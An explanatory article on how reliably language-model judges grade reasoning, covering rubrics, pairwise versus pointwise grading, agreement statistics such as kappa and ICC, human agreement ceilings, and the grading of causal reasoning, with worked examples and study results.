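# How reliably language models grade the quality of reasoning

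## What does it mean for a language model to grade reasoning?

A language model grading a written answer receives the question, the answer and scoring instructions, and returns a score, often with a few sentences of justification. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, or sometimes an autograder. Judges are most useful for open-ended work such as essays, legal memos and policy analyses, which have no answer key and would otherwise usually be graded by someone trained in the subject. Experts are slow and expensive, and even non-experts cost far more than a model. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that in several cases judges matched non-expert graders for less than a thousandth of the time and money.

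Using language models as graders took hold after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge of chatbots. Six models answered 80 two-turn questions, a set called MT-Bench, and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Each vote recorded an overall preference that combined accuracy, relevance and creativity. Benchmark builders have since moved towards rubrics, which are written instructions that spell out what earns a score, and increasingly they pay experts to write them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the change. Its examples include HealthBench, a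 2025 medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues. For law and finance, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) recruited 182 professionals, who produced 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria.

Researchers also use judges' scores to train models. In maths and coding, a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones, but most professional work has no answer that a program can check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used a judge's rubric scores as the reward in medicine and science. Its best method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a judge's direct ratings. A model trained this way will also learn whatever the judge rewards by mistake. Much of the work on risks from advanced AI also lacks checkable answers, so *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al.,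 2026) has people and models rate arguments instead of conclusions.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal description from an earlier survey, which treats the judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge outputs a score, a label or a ranking, and may also explain that result or suggest improvements to the item.

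Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the grading. A holistic rubric yields one overall score. An analytic rubric has a separate score for each dimension, such as factual accuracy or clarity, and an atomic one breaks quality down into yes-or-no criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a toolkit that sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that a good impression on one does not affect the next. The judge replies "met" or "unmet", or reports that it cannot assess the criterion, and adds a sentence or two citing evidence. Code then calculates the weighted score. If three criteria carry weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the answer meets the first and the last, it earns 4 of 6 possible points, or 0.67. Weights can also be negative, so the PRBench experts could deduct points for, say, discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

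A judge's written justification makes its score easier to audit, but it is weak evidence of how the judge arrived at the score. Rao and Callison-Burch call such explanations after-the-fact rationalisations. In a test from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback (2026)*, models chose between two answers and wrote a critique. They often chose the answer that people had preferred but gave a flawed critique. A critique counted as sound if it resembled a human one, which is a rough standard because two good critics can object to different things. Still, the result indicates that a judge can choose the right answer for the wrong reasons.

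### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based grading

A judge model can score one answer on a scale (pointwise grading) or compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie (pairwise grading). Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise grading picks up small differences that separate scores can miss, and that its results tend to change less when the judge model changes. They also note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, so 6 models make 15 pairs and 20 make 190. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. In a deliberately hard test with two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

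The choice between pairwise and pointwise grading depends mostly on what the score is for. *RealMath-Eval (2026)* notes that pairwise grading is central to collecting the preferences that developers use in training. Rubric-based grading and feedback to students need an absolute score. Pointwise scores also suit anyone who wants to know whether a piece of reasoning is good enough to rely on, because a pairwise comparison produces a winner even when both analyses are bad.

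Either kind of grading can include a reference answer, which can help a great deal on questions with a definite solution. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when it solved the problem in a separate step and then received its own solution as a reference. So at least some of the errors happened because the wrong answer misled GPT-4 on problems it could solve.

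References also help on less clear-cut tasks, but the improvement is smaller. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models as pairwise judges on five sets of human-labelled comparisons. Average accuracy was 72.3% with a basic prompt, 74.0% with an earlier prompt that included references written by GPT-4o but gave little guidance on using them, and 79.1% with the same references and detailed instructions.

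Using a reference can be a problem when grading reasoning, because a reference for an open question is one good answer among many. The best prompt in that study includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, so an answer could lose marks for a valid point that the reference's author missed.

### Why checking the conclusion is not enough

A reasoning-quality dimension, such as causal reasoning or argument strength, is a score for how well an answer gets from its evidence to its conclusion. A final-answer check covers only the conclusion. Reasoning carries a lot of weight in professional grading. In *ProfBench (2025)*, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics in chemistry, physics, consulting and finance, 62.9% of the criteria concern reasoning.

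How often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning depends on the material. For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected several models' responses to 2,500 science and engineering problems, and human annotators found a correct result with a flawed derivation in 16.98% of the responses. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports a lower rate in mathematics. Its graders gave up to 7 points for covering the expected steps and 3 for the right answer, and deducted points for faulty reasoning. Of 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 scored 3 or less on process. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found hardly any such cases in another maths dataset, but there a model checked the reasoning instead of people.

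The proposed explanation for that last result is that maths problems have so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one. If so, yes-or-no questions are the worst case, because random guessing gets half of them right. Questions about causes often take this form. In law and finance, where there also tend to be few possible conclusions but many reasons for them, Akyürek and colleagues saw models reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning.

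### An example: the speed limit

Suppose a city lowers the speed limit on its main roads from 50 to 40 km/h. Accidents fall from 400 in the year before the change to 300 in the year after, when fuel prices also rise sharply. A neighbouring city keeps its limit at 50, and its accidents fall by 20%. All of these facts are given in the question, which is whether the lower limit caused the first city's accidents to fall.

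A simple rubric for causal reasoning runs from 0 to 4, with one point for each element.

| Element | The answer earns the point if it… |
|---|---|
| Alternative causes | names another plausible cause and takes it into account |
| Comparison group | compares the city with somewhere the limit did not change |
| Mechanism | explains how a lower limit would prevent accidents |
| Strength of conclusion | claims no more than the evidence supports |

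Here is a fluent answer:

> The results are a clear success for the city. Accidents fell by a quarter within a year of the change. This is what one would expect, because slower drivers have more time to react and need less distance to stop, so fewer close calls end in a collision. The figures prove that the lower limit made the roads safer.

And a terse one:

> The argument doesn't show that changing the speed limit caused the drop to 300. Fuel prices rose, so people probably drove less. The next city kept its limit at 50, and its figure still fell by 20%. The same trend here would give 320, so the new limit may explain the remaining drop of 20.

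The fluent answer scores 1. It explains the mechanism well, but it leaves out fuel prices and the neighbouring city, and its before-and-after comparison cannot "prove" its claim. The terse answer scores 3. It deals with another cause, uses the comparison with the neighbouring city and keeps its conclusion modest, but it never explains why slower traffic would mean fewer accidents. The order would probably reverse on a separate dimension for clarity. A judge that gives one overall score has to weigh these qualities against each other, and readers can't tell from the score how it did so.

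Suppose a later study shows that the neighbouring city installed speed cameras that same year, and that the lower limit did cause most of the fall. The fluent answer's conclusion was then right and the terse answer's was wrong, so a final-answer check would pass only the fluent one. The grades for causal reasoning should stay at 1 and 3, because the question didn't mention cameras and the terse answer reasoned soundly from the information given.

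### Reliability and validity

A grader that gives every answer a 3 would give the same scores every time, even over a hundred runs, and two such graders would agree perfectly. Their scores would still be useless, because they wouldn't distinguish a fluent answer from a terse one.

The always-3 grader has perfect reliability, which is how consistently scores repeat when the same answers are graded again or by another grader. It lacks validity, which is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. The always-3 grader gives the terse answer the right score by luck, so simply counting matching scores can make a judge look better than it is. The next section covers statistics that correct for this.

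Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction into a test in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the surface of a text, and change it when an edit alters what is being assessed. A judge that always gives the same verdict handles every surface edit correctly but misses every edit that should change the verdict. The researchers tested seven judges on whether a claim overreaches its evidence, and human annotators confirmed which edits made a claim overreach. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time after changes to formatting, tone or word order, but changed it only 31.9% of the time after edits that made a claim overreach.

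Judges caught some of those edits more often than others, changing their verdict in 44.5% of cases when an edit extended a claim to a new domain but in only 21.0% when it removed a hedge. In the speed-limit example, removing the hedge would change "may explain the last 20" to "explains the last 20", which is directly relevant to the fourth point of the rubric. The edits were small by design, so a judge might do much better at noticing that a whole line of argument is missing.

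Real judges can also be both consistent and biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose repeat runs agreed almost perfectly but showed the same position bias. Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the first and second positions equally often. These two judges' choices strayed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

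Reliability is easy to check by running the judge again on the same answers. Validity is harder to check, especially for something as abstract as reasoning, because nobody can observe the quality of an argument directly and compare the score with it. *Measuring what Matters (2025)* traces formal tests of validity back to psychology, where researchers faced the same problem with personality. Researchers usually compare a judge's scores with those of experts instead. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this works only if the human scores are sound, and they point to two decades of language-model and text-generation research in which graders worked from vague or missing definitions. If one expert gave the fluent answer a 1 and another gave it a 3, a judge could match either of them, and it would be hard to tell whether the match showed that the judge's score was valid.

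## How is agreement with expert graders measured?

Researchers validate a judge by having it score answers that experts have also scored, then calculating how well the two sets of scores match. At least seven ways of calculating this are common, and the same judge can look excellent by one and useless by another.

### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the expert give the same score. Suppose each of them marks the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

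| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Expert fails | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 72 passes and 7 fails, so exact agreement is 79%. But two graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. If the judge handed out its 85 passes at random, both would pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the answers and both would fail 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, for a chance agreement of 71%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

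kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.79 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.28

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Kappa is low here because the judge failed only 7 of the 20 answers that the expert failed. A judge that passed every answer would have higher exact agreement (80%) but a kappa of 0.

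*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem early on, using 13 judges that marked models' answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Some judges agreed with the human marks more than 90% of the time and still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. Scott's pi was more informative. It is a close relative of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the two graders' combined pass rate (pi would be 0.27 in the example above). When pi was above 0.80, total scores were within about 5 points of the human ones.

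Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the answers deserve the same label. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Command A, gave the same verdict on 90.7% of outcomes, yet their kappa was only 0.40. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests judges on rule violations by coding agents, has several kappas near or below zero. Violations were rare, so chance agreement was close to 1, and a few disagreements about the rare cases were enough to pull kappa down to that level. A low kappa on such a sample may mean that the judge is bad at spotting failures, or that the sample had too few failures to measure this. The table of counts, which has four numbers, helps to distinguish the two.

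### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch alike. On the 0-to-4 rubric for the speed-limit question, a judge that gave a 3 where the expert gave a 4 would lose as much as one that gave a 0. Quadratic-weighted kappa, the usual statistic in essay scoring, squares the size of each miss, so being two points out costs four times as much as being one point out:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

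Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of graders and with missing scores. It also works with labels, ranks or points, depending on how the researcher measures the distance between two scores.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits up the variance of the scores instead:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover noise)

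The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) comes in several versions, and papers do not always specify which one they used. The "consistency" version leaves out the variance between graders, so a judge's leniency doesn't lower the ICC, while the "absolute agreement" version includes it. There are also separate versions for a single grader and for the average of several. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had a modest ICC of about 0.5, but the reliability of the averaged ratings was acceptable. In general, if one grader has an ICC of 0.5, the average of four such graders has an ICC of 0.8.

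Researchers also use the ICC to measure how consistent a judge's scores are across repeated runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The ICC was 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. Across both judges, 45% of the variance in scores was noise between runs.

Correlations measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and Spearman's uses their ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of answers that both graders put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (with an adjustment for ties). Work on philosophical and strategic arguments also uses a ranking error. Mean absolute error is the average gap in points between the two graders' scores, which is easy to understand but has no correction for chance.

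To see how much the choice matters, suppose an expert scores 100 answers on the 0-to-4 rubric and gives each score from 0 to 3 to 25 of them. One judge scores every answer one point higher than the expert did, and another gives every answer a 2.

| Statistic | Judge that adds one point | Judge that always gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 25% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0 |
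| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.67 | −0.09 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 | 0 |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation | 1 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point | 1 point |

The second judge has higher exact agreement with the expert, and the two judges tie on mean absolute error. Yet subtracting a fixed amount from the first judge's scores would recover the expert's scores, while the second judge's scores carry no information about them. If nobody makes that subtraction, the first judge can still do harm despite its perfect correlation with the expert. With a pass mark of 3, the expert would pass 25 answers and the uncorrected first judge would pass 50.

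*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) approximates weighted kappa as the correlation multiplied by a penalty for differences in average and spread between the two sets of scores. So when a paper reports a high correlation but a much lower weighted kappa, the judge is probably too lenient, too harsh, or using a different part of the scale than the experts.

A judge's scores can correlate well with human scores without agreeing closely with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges. Of these, 36 had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80, but only 27 also had a kappa in line with the 0.80 between the humans. Exact agreement can also understate how close scores are. Three judges in *M-GATE* (2026) gave identical scores only 59% of the time on a five-point scale, but they were within one point of each other 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.82.

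### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these statistics on current judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

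| Benchmark | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, exact agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than kappa for every judge, including the newest. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap. There are three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), so chance agreement is about a third. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the reported kappas for judges at that level are around 0.48.

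The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The exact-agreement figures leave out comparisons that the humans called a tie, while the kappas appear to include them. With ties counted, GPT-4's agreement in the original MT-Bench study was only 66%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. RewardBench has no ties, and correcting for chance accounts for nearly all of its gap. Caution is still warranted, because 85% exact agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to only moderate agreement by kappa.

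The ranking of the judges also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by four places or more. This is partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that tiny differences change the order, and partly because the benchmarks measure different things. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45 and 0.46), but on JudgeBench GPT-4o has 0.31 and GPT-5.4 has 0.61. How well a model predicts preferences is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges reasoning.

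Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two consistent but position-biased judges, both had an alpha of 0.99 across repeat runs on MT-Bench, but Qwen's kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29, the third lowest. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off or cut to a minimum where possible, so they might do better when they can think before grading.

### The agreement ceiling

MT-Bench's human raters agreed with each other on only 63% of votes with ties counted, a kappa of about 0.45 by the same rough calculation. Some of the 21 judges have higher kappas and some have lower ones. No judge can agree fully with raters who disagree among themselves, which helps explain why the judges' kappas look mediocre.

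Uto works out the limit using classical test theory, in which each expert's score is the answer's true score plus random error. The true score is the average that a very large pool of experts would give. An expert's reliability is the share of the variance in their scores that comes from true scores. If two experts have equally large random errors, their reliability equals the correlation between their scores. A judge that always gave the true score would correlate with one expert at the square root of that expert's reliability, because only the expert's scores would contain error. If experts correlate with each other at 0.7, the limit is √0.7, or about 0.84.

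Averaging several experts removes some of the noise and raises the ceiling. It also raises the bar for a judge that is merely as good as one expert:

| Judge compared with | Perfect judge | Judge as noisy as one expert |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Average of two experts | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Average of three experts | 0.94 | 0.78 |

A correlation of 0.76 is better than a typical expert's when measured against one other expert, but only typical when measured against the average of two. Papers often treat the agreement between two humans as the highest agreement a judge can reach, which can be far too low. In Uto's simulation with the noisiest graders, two humans had a weighted kappa of 0.48 with each other, while a perfect judge reached 0.80 against their average.

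The opposite mistake is to assume that human graders reach the ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used fluency scores from 80 trained raters, whose average was so reliable that the ceiling was 0.99. A single rater's scores correlated with that average at only 0.62.

Even within one study, a judge can appear better or worse depending on whether it is compared with individual graders or with their majority. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge scored 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person but 0.73 with their majority.

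These calculations assume that experts' errors average out to zero, that they are unrelated to each other and to the quality of the answer, and that all the experts are equally noisy. The formula for weighted kappa also assumes that the judge's scores have the same average and spread as the experts'. Experts' errors can easily become related. In SummEval, a widely used set of 1,600 machine-written summaries, experts gave scores in two rounds and could see each other's earlier scores in the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that increase may come from experts correcting mistakes and some from experts deferring to each other, but both would count as reliability in a ceiling based on the second round.

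A more basic assumption is that the graders are all trying to measure the same thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with SummEval's panels of three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker correlated with the rest of the panel at about 0.62, so they weren't answering at random, and both panels' averages were reliable enough that a judge could have reached a correlation of roughly 0.9 with either. The crowdworkers were measuring something different from the experts, whose scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did.

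If half the experts grading a piece of reasoning think it should deal with every serious objection and the other half care mainly about whether its central inference holds, their disagreement is not random error. The ceiling formula would still produce a number, but the "true score" would average two standards, and possibly none of the experts would accept the result.

Even so, comparing a judge with how well humans agree with each other is much better than using a fixed threshold. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used language models to repeat the text labelling from 14 studies. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and all but one of the models had agreement with the humans of 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28 and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. With a cut-off of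 0.5, most of the models' failures would have been on tasks where the humans failed too.

### The alternative annotator test

Someone deciding whether to use a judge wants to know if it can take an expert's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. At least three experts and the judge score the same sample of answers. Between 50 and 100 answers are usually enough.
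2. The researcher sets one expert aside and checks, for each answer, whether that expert or the judge came closer to the remaining experts. For labels, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who chose the same label. For points, it depends on the size of the gaps.
3. The judge's "advantage" is the share of answers on which it came at least as close as the expert. The expert's advantage is the reverse. Ties count for both.
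4. A t-test checks whether the judge's advantage is significantly greater than the expert's advantage minus a tolerance, epsilon.
5. The researcher repeats this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Epsilon is how much quality the researcher will give up for a cheaper grader. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human graders are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, because experts are the most expensive to hire.

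Suppose the expert comes closer on 30% of answers, the judge on 20%, and they tie on 50%. The advantages are 0.8 for the expert and 0.7 for the judge. The difference of 0.1 is within the tolerance of 0.2, but not significantly so with 100 answers (p is about 0.08). With 200 answers and the same percentages, p is about 0.02, and the judge passes if the other experts give similar results. So a judge can pass even if it is worse than every expert it would replace. That may be a sensible trade for a large benchmark, but a pass doesn't mean the judge is as good as an expert.

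The result also depends heavily on epsilon. In tests on ten datasets, almost every model passed when epsilon was above 0.3 and almost every one failed when it was below 0.05. With the recommended values, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on nine of the datasets, though in some cases only with worked examples in the prompt. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the test to professional reasoning in German law exams.

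Like kappa, the test is less reliable when one score dominates. SummEval's experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for factual consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, had an advantage of 0.87 on that dimension, while other models had around 0.45. But its correlation with the experts over all four dimensions was 0.12. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each dimension separately and giving more weight to rare scores.

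*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't require the same people to score every answer. It draws several human scores for each answer, replaces one at random with the judge's, and checks whether alpha falls by more than a set margin. By default, the margin allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to grow by a tenth. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed group's alpha has to be statistically significantly above 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% of model-dataset pairs passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each pair.

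Both tests use the humans' shared view as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the humans and the judge have in common. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when agreement among the humans is below 0.2, because there is hardly any shared view to preserve.

### Item response models

All of the statistics so far mix together the quality of the answers and the habits of the judge. Item response models, which come from educational testing, try to separate them. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version for ordered scores:

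probability of a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (q − tₖ)))

Here q is the hidden quality of the answer, tₖ is the judge's threshold for giving a score of k, and a is how sharply the judge discriminates between answers just above and just below that threshold. A lenient judge has low thresholds. If a is 2 and an answer's quality is 0, a judge whose threshold for a 3 is −0.5 has a 73% chance of giving it at least a 3, and a judge whose threshold is 0.5 has a 27% chance. When a is low, the judge's scores have little to do with quality, and adjusting its thresholds won't help.

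Choi and colleagues fit this model to scores from four versions of each prompt: the original and copies with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then estimate what share of the variation in the quality estimates is real rather than uncertainty, and count a judge as reliable if this share is above 0.7. When judging whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, all seven judges fell below that threshold, with values from 0.34 to 0.53. They compare a judge with humans only after it passes such checks. That comparison is needed because the model infers "quality" from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently rewards fluent writing may be reliably measuring fluency instead.

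### Answer-level and system-level agreement

Answer-level agreement compares the scores that a judge and human graders give each answer, while system-level agreement compares the average scores or ranks they give the models that wrote the answers. System-level agreement can be high even when answer-level agreement is low, because random errors cancel out over many answers and a judge that is equally harsh on all models leaves their order unchanged. In an extreme case, Thakur and colleagues found that a crude program that only checked whether the response contained a reference answer had a Scott's pi of 0.64, well below the best judges, but its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

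This has encouraged a belief that judges can be trusted to rank systems even when their individual verdicts are poor. Han and Kim (2026) tested this belief in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study that used 4,000 user votes between pairs of answers from nine systems. They predicted that the median Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings and the users' would be above 0.8.

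| Judge | Kappa on single votes | Kendall's tau on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The median was 0.67, so the prediction failed. A tau of 0.89 means that 2 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the wrong order, 0.67 means 6, and 0.17 means 15. The optimistic view was right for two judges. One of them, Haiku, had a kappa of only 0.27 but picked the same winner as the users in 22 of the 23 pairs where the users had a clear favourite. The kappas are probably low in part because each vote came from a single user, who could be careless or have unusual tastes. The votes are also preferences, so the smaller models' better results don't show that they judge quality better.

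Averaging does not remove errors that favour particular systems. In a search-engine example from *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), judges put every ranker built on a language model above "oracle" rankers that should have beaten them, and a larger sample would only have made the wrong order look more certain.

A judge that treats every system alike can still rank them in the wrong order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that consistent behaviour across systems is enough to recover the ranking when there are two possible scores, but not when there are three or more. With pass and fail, a system with more good answers gets more passes, provided that the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. On a scale of 1 to 3, a judge might score every answer correctly except those that deserve a 2, which it gives a 3. If one system's answers deserve 60% 3s and 40% 1s, and another's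 all deserve 2s, the correct averages are 2.2 and 2. The judge gives them averages of 2.2 and 3, which reverses their order.

Whether system-level or answer-level agreement matters depends on how the grades are used. A benchmark that ranks models needs system-level agreement. Essay feedback and decisions about whether to rely on a particular analysis need answer-level agreement. So does training a model on a judge's scores, because each answer is rewarded individually.

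### What a study needs to report

To make an agreement figure interpretable, a study must report which statistic and version it used, whether ties count, and whether the model is compared with one expert, the experts' average or their majority. It should also report how well the experts agreed with each other on the same answers, who they were, how many scored each answer and whether they worked independently. Results for each dimension should be reported separately, since a good result on clarity can hide a bad one on causal reasoning. The distributions of model and expert scores show whether either grades more leniently and whether certain labels dominate, and mean absolute error shows how far the model's scores typically are from the experts'.

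Studies should also report the judge's exact model and prompt, whether reasoning was on, and how much the scores changed between runs. For pairwise grading, Norman and colleagues recommend showing every pair in both orders, running the judge at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, including one based on preferences and one based on correctness.

Kappa is imprecise when the sample is small. In the pass-or-fail example at the start, kappa was 0.28 on 100 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.55, so the judge might be anywhere from no better than chance to moderately good. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take around 760 answers.

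## How well do judges grade causal reasoning?

A causal claim is a claim that one thing made another happen, or that changing the first would change the second. Experts who grade the reasoning behind such a claim usually check five things, but most rubrics for causal reasoning cover only some of them.

The best-known problem in causal reasoning is confounding, where a third factor produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the example of hot weather, which increases both ice-cream sales and drownings. Graders also check the direction of causation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) uses the example of firms that adopt AI agents and hold fewer meetings, perhaps because they adopted the agents to cut meetings.

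A good answer should also explain the mechanism, meaning the steps between cause and effect. In *QoEReasoner* (2026), which diagnoses poor service in mobile networks, experts gave the top score only to answers that traced a complete chain from the root cause through an intermediate mechanism to the observed problem. A good answer should also address the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the cause. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) say an explanation of a software failure should identify what would have to change for the failure to disappear. Finally, the conclusion should be no stronger than the evidence. The speed-limit rubric gave a point for each of these criteria except direction.

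### Answering a causal question is a different task

Much of the research on language models and causation tests whether the models can answer causal questions. CLadder, a 2023 benchmark with about 10,000 problems, supplies the causal relationships and the probabilities, so every problem has one correct answer. Okumura points out that this leaves out whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion at all, a question that comes up constantly in practice. A grader also has to find the gaps in someone else's argument and decide how much they matter.

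A model can fail at answering and still do reasonably well at grading. Du and colleagues gave models simulated data about a drink and asked whether it was good for people's health. GPT-4o concluded that the drink was beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. The researchers then used GPT-4o as a judge, with a rubric that listed the points a good answer should make, and its scores were fairly close to those given by statisticians. Because the rubric already contained much of the causal reasoning, a judge that has to identify the confounder itself could do far worse.

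### Checking for known errors

CausalPitfalls, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, has 75 questions about common errors in causal inference. They wrote the equations that generated the data, so they know the true effects. In one dataset, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. An answer earns full credit if it identifies age as the confounder, describes the effect within each age group and warns that the overall figure is misleading. It earns partial credit if it notices the discrepancy but does not adjust for age properly.

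Three PhD students in statistics graded 150 answers, and GPT-4o's scores differed from their average by 11% of the maximum score (mean absolute error). Du and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o reliably mirrors expert grading. But most of the answers were bad, and a judge that gave every answer a zero would have an error equal to the students' average score, which is small when answers are poor.

| Category | Average score of answers | Gap between GPT-4o and statisticians |
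|---|---|---|
| Interventions and experiments | 36% | 5 points |
| Generalising to other settings | 24% | 5 points |
| Confounding | 25% | 8 points |
| Counterfactuals | 10% | 15 points |
| Inferring causal structure | 15% | 15 points |
| Mediation (effects that pass through an intermediate step) | 36% | 17 points |

The middle column averages GPT-4o's scores for all ten models in the benchmark, with and without code. If the statisticians' averages were similar, a judge that gave every answer zero would have had a gap of about 25 points on confounding, compared with GPT-4o's 8, and about 10 points on counterfactuals, compared with GPT-4o's 15. So the study is decent evidence that GPT-4o can check whether an answer handles a known confounder, but weak evidence that it can grade counterfactual reasoning. The study had only 25 answers per category, and it compared GPT-4o with the statisticians'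 average, so it gives no ceiling based on how well the statisticians agreed with each other.

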